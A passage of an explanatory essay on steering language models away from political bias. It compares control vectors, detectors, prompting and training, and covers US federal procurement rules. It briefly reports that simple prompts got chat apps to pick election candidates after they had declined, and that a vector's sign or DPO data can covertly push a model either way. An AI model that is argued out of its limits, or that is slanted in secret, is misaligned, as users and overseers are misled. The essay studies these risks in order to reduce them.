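Political researchers could check how well the pairs agree before steering. If a pair on taxes and a pair on immigration both give the difference (2, 0), each has a cosine similarity of 1 with their average. If immigration gives (0, 2) instead, the average is (1, 1) and the similarity drops to 0.71, so the vector points partly away from both topics. Nadeem's first study kept only pairs of prompts with very different meanings, which makes poor agreement more likely.

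In a small test, *How Far Can You Steer?* built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and applied them to questions about language-processing research, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but clearly so in only nine. Vectors that had worked on their own subject typically kept a little less than half of their effect on the other.

### Steering only when a detector fires

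One way to reduce the loss of general capability is to leave most activations unchanged. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains a linear probe to recognise activations that precede a stereotyped answer. While the model runs, FairSteer applies this probe to the last token's activation at a layer between the 13th and the 15th. It adds a difference-of-means vector only if the probe's estimated probability of an unbiased answer is below one half.

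Across six models, MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. However, the detector's training data included 10,266 examples from MMLU alongside 58,492 from BBQ. If the detector learned to treat MMLU questions as unbiased, it will seldom fire on them, so the score can hardly change. Scores on two science benchmarks that were not in the training data also barely moved, which is better evidence that steering preserves capability, though both are also multiple-choice.

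FairSteer's clearest result comes from a test that removed the detector and applied the vector to every question. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were then less accurate on BBQ than they were without steering, even though their bias scores improved.

| Model | No steering | Constant push | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |

In the two Llama 2 models, the constant push still helped, but less than steering with the detector. The paper reports identical constant-push results for two Vicuna models of different sizes, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake. It gives no MMLU scores for the constant push, so it is unclear how much general capability the detector preserved.

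Detectors can trigger steering at the wrong time. Siu and colleagues tested one that compares the prompt's activations with a stored pattern. For refusal, it kept the full effect with far fewer side effects. For social bias, it triggered too often because questions about bias looked too much like ordinary instructions. A political detector would face a similar difficulty with a question about where to live or how to heat a house. *FineSteer* (2026) first decides whether to steer, then composes a different vector for each query.

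Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, make the decision token by token, in larger models than most of this research uses: Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. They gave each model an instruction to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back toward honesty or compassion. One rule moves an activation to a target position *s* if its current position *p* = *h* · *v* lies below a threshold *m*. Another reflects it across the threshold:

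*h*′ = *h* + 2α(*m* − *p*)*v* if *p* < *m*, and *h*′ = *h* otherwise.

All the methods largely restored the intended behaviour. A constant push lowered scores the most on MMLU and two tests of conversational answers, and the reflecting rule preserved them best.

The reflecting rule would need care when applied to political leaning, because it can turn a left-wing activation into a right-wing one. With honesty, moving an activation well past the threshold is fine because one side is good and the other is bad. In the toy model, where the midpoint is 2, a full reflection (α = 1) would move the average left-wing activation from 3 to 1, where right-wing activations lie. Only α = ½ stops at the midpoint, and a second rule would have to handle activations that start on the right.

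The confidence-based rule in Nadeem's second study also varies the steering strength from token to token, but it would apply strong steering to a predictable line of code and weaker steering to an uncertain political sentence.

### Steering during training

Developers can also steer a model during training, so that it needs no steering when people use it. Researchers working with Anthropic proposed this in 2025 for persona vectors, which are control vectors for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software starts from a plain-language description of a trait, prompts the model to show it and to avoid it, and takes the difference between the model's mean activations in the two cases. Developers can subtract this vector when the model is in use, or add it during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the trait. Because the added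 vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning shifts the weights less towards it, and the developers remove the vector afterwards.

Proponents of steering during training favor it because it preserves MMLU accuracy. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sycophancy and hallucination vectors in three models. As steering strength increased, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points for any model and trait, and the text stayed coherent. But at the highest strength, hallucination scores were still 70% or more in every model.

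Subtracting the vector at inference time brought both traits below 6%, usually with little loss of coherence, though in Llama 3.1 8B the hallucination vector cut coherence to 40%. The comparison with steering during training is uneven because Tang and colleagues subtracted the vector from the original models, which already showed much less of both traits. They also measured MMLU only for steering during training, so we cannot tell from their audit which method preserves more capability.

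A model's exam score can stay steady while its other behavior changes substantially. In Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU accuracy stayed between 69.6% and 70.3%, while hallucination steering during training cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%. This side effect was welcome, and much of it may have come from undoing damage caused by the fine-tuning data, but the MMLU scores did not reflect it.

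A political version would add a left-leaning vector while fine-tuning on left-leaning text. This might stop the new training from adding to the model's leaning, but it would not obviously remove a leaning already in the weights.

### Long answers and work with tools

Steering at a constant strength can do more harm in long answers, because each steered token becomes part of the text that the model reads next. Herbster and colleagues tested this in five-turn conversations about honesty and ten-turn conversations about emotional support. Under constant steering, the models repeated themselves heavily, both within and across replies. Rules that adjusted the steering at each token caused much less repetition.

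*How Far Can You Steer?* found a rarer failure at strengths that had met the 3-point exam budget. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, all 12 from Llama 3.1 8B, at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens. Bhandari and Wade had similar trouble when they steered the length of a model's written reasoning. They could lengthen the reasoning gradually until it ran on without stopping, but could shorten it by only 12% to 30% before it failed abruptly.

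Larger models may also resist steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used sparse-autoencoder features to steer models off the subject of a question. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often. If political steering triggered the same response, a long answer could begin on one political side and end on the other.

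There is even less evidence for agents, which use software tools over many steps. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) made five models call tools less by adding a vector and more by ablating it. Fewer calls lowered performance in two of the three kinds of task, while extra calls usually didn't improve it and often made it worse. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) surveyed such experiments and found that they mostly test a single decision, such as whether to call a tool, or a swap between two tools.

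The political experiments have tested steering on multiple-choice answers, sentence completions and short essays, but not on long agent tasks. An agent that researches housing policy for an hour makes hundreds of choices about what to search for, read and quote. A test of political steering on that task would need to check both the slant of the final report and whether the agent still finds the right documents.

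## Does reducing political leaning conflict with truthfulness, safety or helpfulness?

Steering can make a model worse at handling politics without lowering its exam scores. The model might hedge about settled facts, or write a weak speech when a user wanted a rousing one. Some critics argue that reducing a left lean necessarily makes a model less truthful, because the lean comes partly from being truthful, and one experiment seems to support them.

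### Training on facts, testing on opinions

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores texts. Training then makes high-scoring texts more likely. Earlier research had found that models shift left during this stage. But the training data usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was hard to tell which of them caused the shift.

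Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied the effect of training for truthfulness alone. They trained reward models on true and false statements, using all 12 combinations of three sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, and four datasets. The datasets were TruthfulQA, one based on Wikipedia facts, one of science questions, and one of 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by language models. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, which GPT-3.5 wrote to be similar in style and length.

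Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also scored left-leaning statements higher.

Fulay and colleagues had not expected this and looked for simpler explanations. One was that the factual data contained politics. They found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other collections, but the lean appeared even though they had removed that content before training. Another was that false and right-leaning statements might share a style, such as using more negations. They tested this with a simple model that uses only short runs of words. Its lean resembled that of the full models on the machine-written facts, so style may explain that result, but there was no clear resemblance on the other three collections. They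 leave the cause open.

Their results by topic make the critics' explanation less likely. The table gives the estimated score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones. I calculated each difference by adding the overall and topic-specific effects in the paper's regression.

 

| Topic | Trained on facts | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.232 | −0.669 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 | −0.538 |
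| Renewable energy | −0.111 | −0.860 |
| Immigration | −0.101 | −0.349 |
| Climate change | −0.066 | −1.371 |
| Taxation | +0.031 | +0.125 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 | −0.483 |

Negative numbers indicate a preference for the left, and the two columns use different scales. In the first column, the gap on unions is more than three times the gap on climate change, although scientific facts can't settle how much power unions should have. If the fact-trained models leaned left because the left is correct about more facts, climate change should be near the top of that column. The same models favour the right on the death penalty. The experiment shows that training on facts can shift political scores, but it is weak evidence that left-leaning views are more often true. Fulay and colleagues also concede that the models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth.

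In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared models with the parties' positions in the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice quiz, and found that the models leaned toward left-wing parties, with the strongest lean in larger models. That fits the size effect, though larger models may differ in other ways too. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found that ChatGPT disproportionately rejected statements related to the AfD, a far-right German party, even when it lacked the relevant knowledge. A model that rejects claims it cannot assess is not being truthful, so developers could presumably remove that part of the lean without making the model less accurate.

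### False balance

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes the general case against reducing the lean. He starts from the common goal of making models helpful, harmless and honest. An honest model follows the best evidence, he argues, so it will contradict the far right more often, because denial of climate change and vaccine efficacy is more common there. A harmless model avoids hate speech and exclusion, both concerns that progressives stress. He concludes that a model with both qualities must lean left, and that calling this a bias undermines the attempt to make models safe.

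On settled facts, the argument from honesty is convincing. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism and the model gives each side a paragraph, the answer would score well on a crude measure of balance but mislead the user. A judge that applied OpenAI's rule against one-sided coverage too literally would mark down the accurate answer. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, warn about this problem, which they call "both-sidesism". They add that the quality of the available information may differ between political viewpoints, so a model that gives them equal space may have to use worse sources.

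Evidence alone cannot settle most political disputes. Evidence about job losses matters to the minimum wage debate, but it cannot determine how to weigh one person's lost job against another's higher wage. A model can say firmly that humans are warming the planet and still decline to recommend a carbon tax. Developers can also address unequal treatment of political views as a separate problem. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* targets covert bias of this kind through training that does not ask the model to treat false claims as true.

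The argument from harmlessness is weaker. Hagendorff notes that companies' guidelines leave out values that conservatives emphasise, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. If companies chose which values to include, the lean results from that choice, and they could have chosen differently. He could reply that adding those values would make models more harmful, but left and right disagree about what counts as harm. He also cites research linking left-led governments to lower inequality and better health. Those are correlations, and even if the policies caused the outcomes, that would not show whether a particular answer about taxes is fair. A more practical safety concern is that any steering can disturb safeguards that developers have trained into a model.

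### Can one vector separate facts from values?

Adding a control vector shifts factual answers in the same way as opinions. Suppose that in the toy model, where the midpoint is 2, the statement that humans are warming the planet sits at 3 because it appears more often in left-wing texts. A recommendation of a carbon tax also sits at 3. Adding −1 moves both to the midpoint. The developer may want this for the recommendation, but it could make the model express doubt about the science.

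One possible remedy is to remove from the political vector whatever it shares with a direction for truth. If *v* is the political vector and *t* is a truth direction of length one, the corrected vector is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *t*)*t*.

Suppose the truth direction is *t* = (1, 0) and the steering vector is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap *v* · *t* is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6*t* from *v* gives the corrected vector (0, 0.8). Steering along the corrected vector does not change an activation's position on the truth direction.

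This works only if *t* still tracks truth on political subjects. Kozlowski's team trained probes on uncontroversial examples, and on contested claims the probes gave different readings depending on whether the model was playing a liberal or a conservative. The relationship between truthfulness and politics also varies between models. When Siu's team steered models against hallucination, some moved to the right and others to the left. A correction designed for one model might therefore fail in another.

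A developer could instead use a detector that switches the vector on only for value questions, but many questions combine facts and values. The answer to "Would a higher minimum wage help poor families?" depends on evidence about jobs and prices, but also on which families count as poor and how to weigh gains against losses. A single sentence of the answer may contain both factual claims and value judgments, so even a detector that works token by token would often be unable to separate them reliably.

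A constant vector therefore seems unlikely to separate facts from values, while a vector with a detector might do so in clear cases. Researchers could check this by asking the model, before and after steering, about facts that are awkward for each side, such as human-caused warming and the far lower number of deaths per unit of energy from nuclear power than from coal. None of the political steering experiments described so far reports such a test.

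### What the US government requires

US federal agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles, truthfulness and neutrality. This requirement comes from *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order covers only federal purchases and says that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

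The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. A model may therefore give a one-sided answer when the evidence is one-sided. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

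The administration's best evidence is that deliberate attempts to make models fairer have sometimes made them less accurate. For example, the order cites an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. Correcting that behavior would make the model both more truthful and more politically neutral.

They can also conflict. Suppose a federal employee asks a model about unconscious bias in hiring. Truth-seeking requires an accurate account of the research, including where researchers disagree. But under the order, incorporating the concept of unconscious bias into a model counts as DEI. The exception for judgments prompted by users probably protects the answer, but a cautious company might still steer its model away from the subject. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute that opposes the order, predicts that it will promote censorship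 and make AI less reliable.

Read literally, the order's ban on intentional partisan judgments could be a bigger problem for corrective steering than for the lean it corrects. A company that adds a vector to push a left-leaning model to the right is intentionally changing the politics of its output, whereas a lean that emerged from the training data may be unintended. The company could answer that its aim is neutrality, or make the steering visible to users.

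### From principles to contracts

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry out the order. His memo, issued by the White House budget office on 11 December 2025, repeats the two principles but omits the reference to DEI. It required agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and to put the principles into new contracts for language models. National security systems are exempt, though the memo encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

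The memo relies on disclosure and sets no score that a model must reach. Sellers must provide basic documents and a way for users to report violations. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt and the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts. It can also ask sellers that did not develop the model about any controls they have added. The memo's examples of such controls include fine-tuning and filters but not steering, although a control vector seems to qualify. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

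Agencies have since written different rules. The first draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, required contractors to make commercial efforts to comply. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the June 2026 draft dropped that qualification and required contractors to ensure compliance. Another law firm, Venable (2026), quotes a ban on embedding partisan judgments through fine-tuning, system prompts or "other configuration methods", which seems to include steering.

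Industry groups objected. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports a contractors' coalition's argument that companies that only supply or operate someone else's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality. The GSA mostly gave way. The final clause, described by Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, drops the ban on partisan judgments and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias. A new control vector could be such a change.

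The Pentagon kept both principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a 20 October memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and provides sample contract language that buyers can adapt to the risks of each purchase. A company selling the same model to both agencies could therefore face a neutrality requirement in one contract and mainly a factuality requirement in the other.

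### Vance's speech

On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance widened the argument beyond federal purchases. Speaking at Samford University in Alabama, he said that political bias in AI threatens free speech (Zimmermann, 2026, *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*). According to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), he argued that the people behind almost all powerful models, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, hold very secular and progressive views. He said the developers will build those views into every answer unless the public can hold them to account.

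As an example, Vance said Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. According to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a roundup of the coverage, news outlets repeated this claim without further detail, so it is hard to know what the homeowner had asked for or why the model made the change.

Vance is right that many tests find a left lean and that a few companies' choices can affect a very large number of conversations. But a lean does not show that developers intended it. Fulay's reward models leaned left after training on facts with almost no political content. Convovo's election audit also complicates Vance's exception for Musk, since his company's Grok named the Republican in more than 90% of its major-party picks. Molloy (2026), in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, objects that Vance exempted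 the one developer who has "been caught doing it". But Vance exempted Musk from the charge of being progressive, which is different from calling Grok neutral.

### Speeches, simulated voters and minority views

Even if officials agreed on a standard, users might not want a neutral model. Fisher and colleagues also argue that complete neutrality is impossible, because moderate views are themselves a political position and refusing to act tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. They judge each by whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves users in control. The table lists what each approach gives up, based on their judgment rather than an experiment.

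| Approach | What it involves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Offering related information instead of an answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Giving similar answers whoever is asking | User control |
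| Reflective neutrality | Giving users a system that shares their leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Disclosing a system's overall leaning | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

A fixed control vector comes closest to uniform neutrality because it applies the same push for every user. Users can't adjust it, which matters most when they ask for partisan text. If a campaign worker requests a left-wing speech, a vector that weakens the speech makes the model less helpful without making it fairer. If the vector pushes only to the right, it may also leave speeches for right-wing candidates unweakened, in which case the model would not treat the two sides equally.

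Simulated voters raise a similar problem. A researcher might ask a model to play many different voters to test a survey before paying real people to take it. Suppose that 45 simulated voters start two points left of centre, 45 start two points right, and a minority of 10 start four points right. Adding a constant vector moves them all by the same amount, which shifts the whole electorate but preserves the differences between voters. Keeping everyone within one point of the centre puts the minority in the same place as the mainstream right. Setting everyone to the midpoint removes all disagreement. Real models may respond less neatly. Zhang, for example, steered a simulated conservative to the right and got more votes for Biden.

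Steering could also distort views that do not fit on a left-right axis. A small religious community might want generous welfare and strict limits on abortion. These views average out to a moderate position, but neither is moderate, and a vector that pulls each answer toward the centre would misrepresent both. The political steering experiments have not measured this effect. Fisher and colleagues point out that refusing political questions could also harm minorities, because a model might not tell them what their rights are.

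A natural solution is to steer only when the user has not asked for a particular side. This would protect the campaign worker and the survey researcher if the software can recognise such requests. The federal order likewise exempts judgments that users prompt. However, some users want the model's own opinion, and Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their views. In those cases, a developer has to choose between what users like and what it considers fair.

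### Who sets the direction?

The same control vector can push a model left or right, as it did with Kim's essays. If *h* + α*v* moves answers to the right, *h* − α*v* will usually move them to the left, though not always by the same amount. Anyone who controls the software that runs a model could reverse the sign without retraining the model or changing its weights.

Users can understand a system prompt such as "favour neither party", but they would learn almost nothing from a published steering vector, which might be a list of 4,096 numbers. A useful disclosure would include the texts used to build the vector, the steering strength, and test results with and without steering. Outsiders would also need to repeat the tests on the running product, because a company could change the strength later. The GSA's reporting rule gives federal buyers some protection against such changes, but it does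 not cover people who use the same model at home.

Government oversight again raises the question of who has control, because officials also have political views. The Brennan Center fears that the present administration will use its purchasing power to promote censorship. Vance, according to Semblen, warned that without new legislation the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history. Both worry about what their opponents could do with influence over the same systems. A future administration could keep the ban on "ideological dogmas" and change which ideas it counts as dogma.

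## How does steering compare with prompting and retraining?

Instead of steering, a developer who wants more balanced political answers can put an instruction in the prompt or train the model further. Both are standard practice, so steering is worth using only if it has some advantage over them. Few experiments on political leaning have compared all three methods on the same test, so much of the evidence comes from work on other subjects.

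### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that many later steering papers use. It covers 500 concepts in two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. There are eight tasks, half of which test whether a method can detect a concept in text and half whether it can make the model write about it. In a steering task, the model gets an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and has to work in a concept, such as baseball. A model judge gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The final score is the harmonic mean,

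3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*).

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. A steered model that mentions baseball in every line but never writes the poem it was asked for therefore scores zero.

| Method | What it changes | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the text that the model reads | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | activations, through a trained edit | 0.741 |
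| Supervised fine-tuning | weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | small added weight matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | activations, along an averaged direction | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | activations, along a dictionary direction | 0.165 |

Prompting scored highest by a wide margin, and the difference of means, the usual recipe for a control vector, scored about a quarter as much. LoReFT also changes activations, and it beat both methods that change weights, so changing activations does not by itself explain the low score. The lowest-scoring methods use directions that were not trained to produce the desired text.

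Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters for judging how well researchers understand a model's activations, but a developer choosing a tool can use whichever one works. They also found answers that clearly matched the concept but to which the judge gave zero points, so some of its scores are wrong.

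The ranking may not carry over to politics, since mentioning baseball is a very different task from treating two parties fairly. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also notes that AxBench's concepts come from autoencoder features, which are often very specific. In its own tests, prompting did better overall, though steering could match it on the broadest behaviours. Removing a slant on rent control without changing the facts is a fine-grained behaviour, unlike a general push to the right, and steering fell behind on finer behaviours.

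*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviours, but it used GPT-4 for prompting and Llama 3.1 8B for steering and fine-tuning, so any gap between prompting and the other two could come from the models instead of the methods.

### Later steering methods

Since AxBench, researchers have narrowed the gap between steering and prompting, mostly by training the steering interventions. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained interventions on preferences between texts, so that the same intervention can either introduce a concept or suppress it. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this substantially narrowed the gap but did not close it.

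Their method did have a clear advantage in suppressing concepts, because it withstood attacks in the prompt that defeated an instruction to suppress the same concept. This could matter for politics, because users can often argue a model out of its instructions. Convovo's lead researcher said that simple prompts got chat apps to pick a candidate after they had declined. A control vector acts on the activations whatever the user writes, though a clever prompt might still shift them enough to cancel its effect.

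*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering to imitate the effect of a prompt, with a strength that varies from token to token. Its results on AxBench compare favourably with those of prompting. Steering of this kind would presumably reproduce any political slant in the prompt it imitates.

Which method works best also depends on the task. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, a new, tuned method beat the difference of means on AxBench by 75% to 151%, but prompting still came first. On tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, however, the new method beat prompting in all three models. Prompting seems to do best when the instruction is easy to carry out, such as "mention baseball". In Zou's experiments, by contrast, asking Llama 2 to be truthful did not improve its TruthfulQA score.

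Political balance probably includes both kinds of task. A model can easily follow an instruction to present both sides, but it may have more trouble avoiding wording that favours one side, since the slant may lie in dozens of small choices that each look reasonable.

Steering may have smaller side effects than prompting or retraining. In one test in *Shifting Perspectives*, steering against social bias lowered Mistral's exam scores much less than prompting or fine-tuning did. But the fine-tuning used a narrow set of bias questions, and broader training might lower scores less.

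### Training for consistency

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, from the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, examines those small choices. It defines covert political bias as a slant that comes from handling matching requests differently, without stating an opinion. In its main example, GPT-5.5 answered the same critical request about two religions. It wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam, and criticized particular governments and movements instead.

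The paper sorts 38 techniques of this kind into seven categories:

- information selection, such as citing only the studies that help one side
- framing and emphasis, such as burying an awkward fact in the middle of a paragraph
- linguistic manipulation, such as writing that one side "noted" something and the other "claimed" it
- agency and causality, such as blaming one side's failures on character and the other's on circumstances
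- sourcing and authority, such as calling one expert respected and another partisan
- rhetorical deflection, such as answering a criticism by accusing the critic's side of the same thing
- epistemic double standards, such as demanding stronger evidence from one side.

The third-to-last category also includes false balance, so a judge that applies the list properly should not reward a model for giving a fringe view equal space.

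To measure covert bias, the researchers matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They put each subject into five templates, including "Argue that … is …", with each of the words "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", which gave 1,000 pairs of requests (50 × 5 × 4). For sentiment consistency, a judge read both answers in a pair and scored the difference in treatment as none, slight or frequent. For helpfulness consistency, a judge read each answer alone and rated it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The researchers averaged each set of scores and converted it to a percentage, where higher is better.

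The sentiment and helpfulness measures each detect a failure that the other misses. A model that hedges on everything treats both sides alike but helps neither. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, came close to this, with 48.6% for sentiment and only 24.4% for helpfulness. A model that fully complies with every request is helpful, but its rhetoric may be harsher toward one side. Unlike an average of positions, sentiment consistency does not let a left slant on one pair cancel a right slant on another.

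Helpfulness consistency, despite its name, does not compare the two sides, so a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right would get 50%, the same as one that partly helps both. Some of the pairs are also poorly matched. One requires an argument that systemic racism is good and another that rugged individualism is good. A model that argues only for rugged individualism loses points, though few people would call that political bias.

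### The reward and its results

The training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which a language model narrowed to about 500 political ones. Half of the 1,000 training prompts asked how good or bad a particular position or figure is, and answers to these were rewarded only for helpfulness. The other half were open requests of the form "Tell me about …". For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers, one with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin. A judge then placed the trained model's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5.

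The reward for an open request is a balance score multiplied by a substance score. The balance score is 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for a somewhat slanted one and 1 for a strongly slanted one. The substance score is 3 for a substantive answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 0 for an empty or broken answer.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Somewhat slanted and substantive | 2 × 3 = 6 |
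| Balanced fence-sitting | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Balanced but empty | 4 × 0 = 0 |

This scoring method penalizes hedging, which the keyword scores in the control-vector experiments did not. But it also scores a slightly slanted answer higher than a balanced one that reaches no conclusion, because an answer must reach a verdict, even a qualified one, to count as substantive. A developer who wants the model to withhold its opinion would have to change that rule.

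The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Training changes only small weight matrices added to the model. GPT-5.5 scored the final test, so the model could not do well just by learning which answers Gemini scores highly.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
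|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with a system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

These are large improvements. A helpfulness score of 95.1% means the two sides got similar help, because even if one side scored 100%, the other would have scored 90.2%. But slanted wording remained common. If slight bias lowers the score half as much as frequent bias, a score of 61.5% means that between 39% and 77% of the pairs still showed some bias.

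The training prompts closely resemble one of the five test templates, which might inflate the results. But scores also rose on the other four templates. Even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's paired requests, which use quite different wording. With three other judges, the trained model still came first on both measures, though its sentiment consistency fell as low as 45.2%.

The training also shifted the model's policy preferences, though it did not target them. On a scale built from simulated politicians, where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney +9.5, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, so it still leaned left, but less than before. The paper gives no scores on general exams, so it doesn't show whether the training made the model worse at mathematics or coding. All the tests were single exchanges, mostly on American or Western subjects.

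The last two rows of the table compare training with prompting. Adding the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its chat app raised Claude's sentiment consistency by 11.5 points and lowered its helpfulness by 11.9. The researchers conclude that prompting alone does not remove covert bias. That is fair for this prompt, but helpfulness fell partly because the prompt tells Claude to end persuasive pieces with opposing views, while the judge marks down any answer with more than a brief caveat. The researchers did not test a control vector on the same pairs, which would have been the most useful comparison for deciding whether to steer.

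### Training toward either side

Training can also create a lean. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) took posts from Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. Llama 3 70B discarded unsuitable posts. For each remaining post, it wrote an instruction that the post could answer, then one response that fitted the chosen ideology and one that opposed it.

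The researchers used these pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For an answer *y*, let

*r*(*y*) = β log(new probability of *y* / original probability of *y*).

Training lowers the loss −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The formula contains no political term, so swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the lean, much as changing the sign of a control vector does.

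Agiza and colleagues used a single graphics processor and pairs of preferred and rejected answers to shift Llama 3 8B to the right (2,800 pairs) or to the left (2,300 pairs). They also shifted Mistral 7B to the right. The shifts appeared in both GPT-4's ratings and the Political Compass Test, although the ratings covered only five prompts, two of which were identical. The training may have changed more than the models' opinions, because in one right-leaning pair the preferred answer relies on Fox News and Breitbart for information, while the rejected one cross-checks several outlets and fact-checking sites.

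The same method can steer a model toward neutrality if the preferred answers are neutral. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to keep summaries unbiased when the request is slanted. Slanted requests lowered the quality of summaries by similar amounts in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so a larger model would not have solved the problem.

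### Political neurons

Fine-tuning on one political topic often shifts a model's stance on others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) traced this to individual neurons, the units inside a model's feed-forward layers. For each of six topics, they fine-tuned one copy of a model to lean left and another to lean right. They then selected the 5% of neurons whose activity differed most between the two copies.

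About 4.35% of all neurons were selected for every topic, and the researchers call these general political neurons. Another 0.65% were specific to a topic. The cutoff fixes the total at 5%, so these figures don't measure how much of a model is political. The overlap is more informative, since 87% of the neurons selected for one topic were selected for all six.

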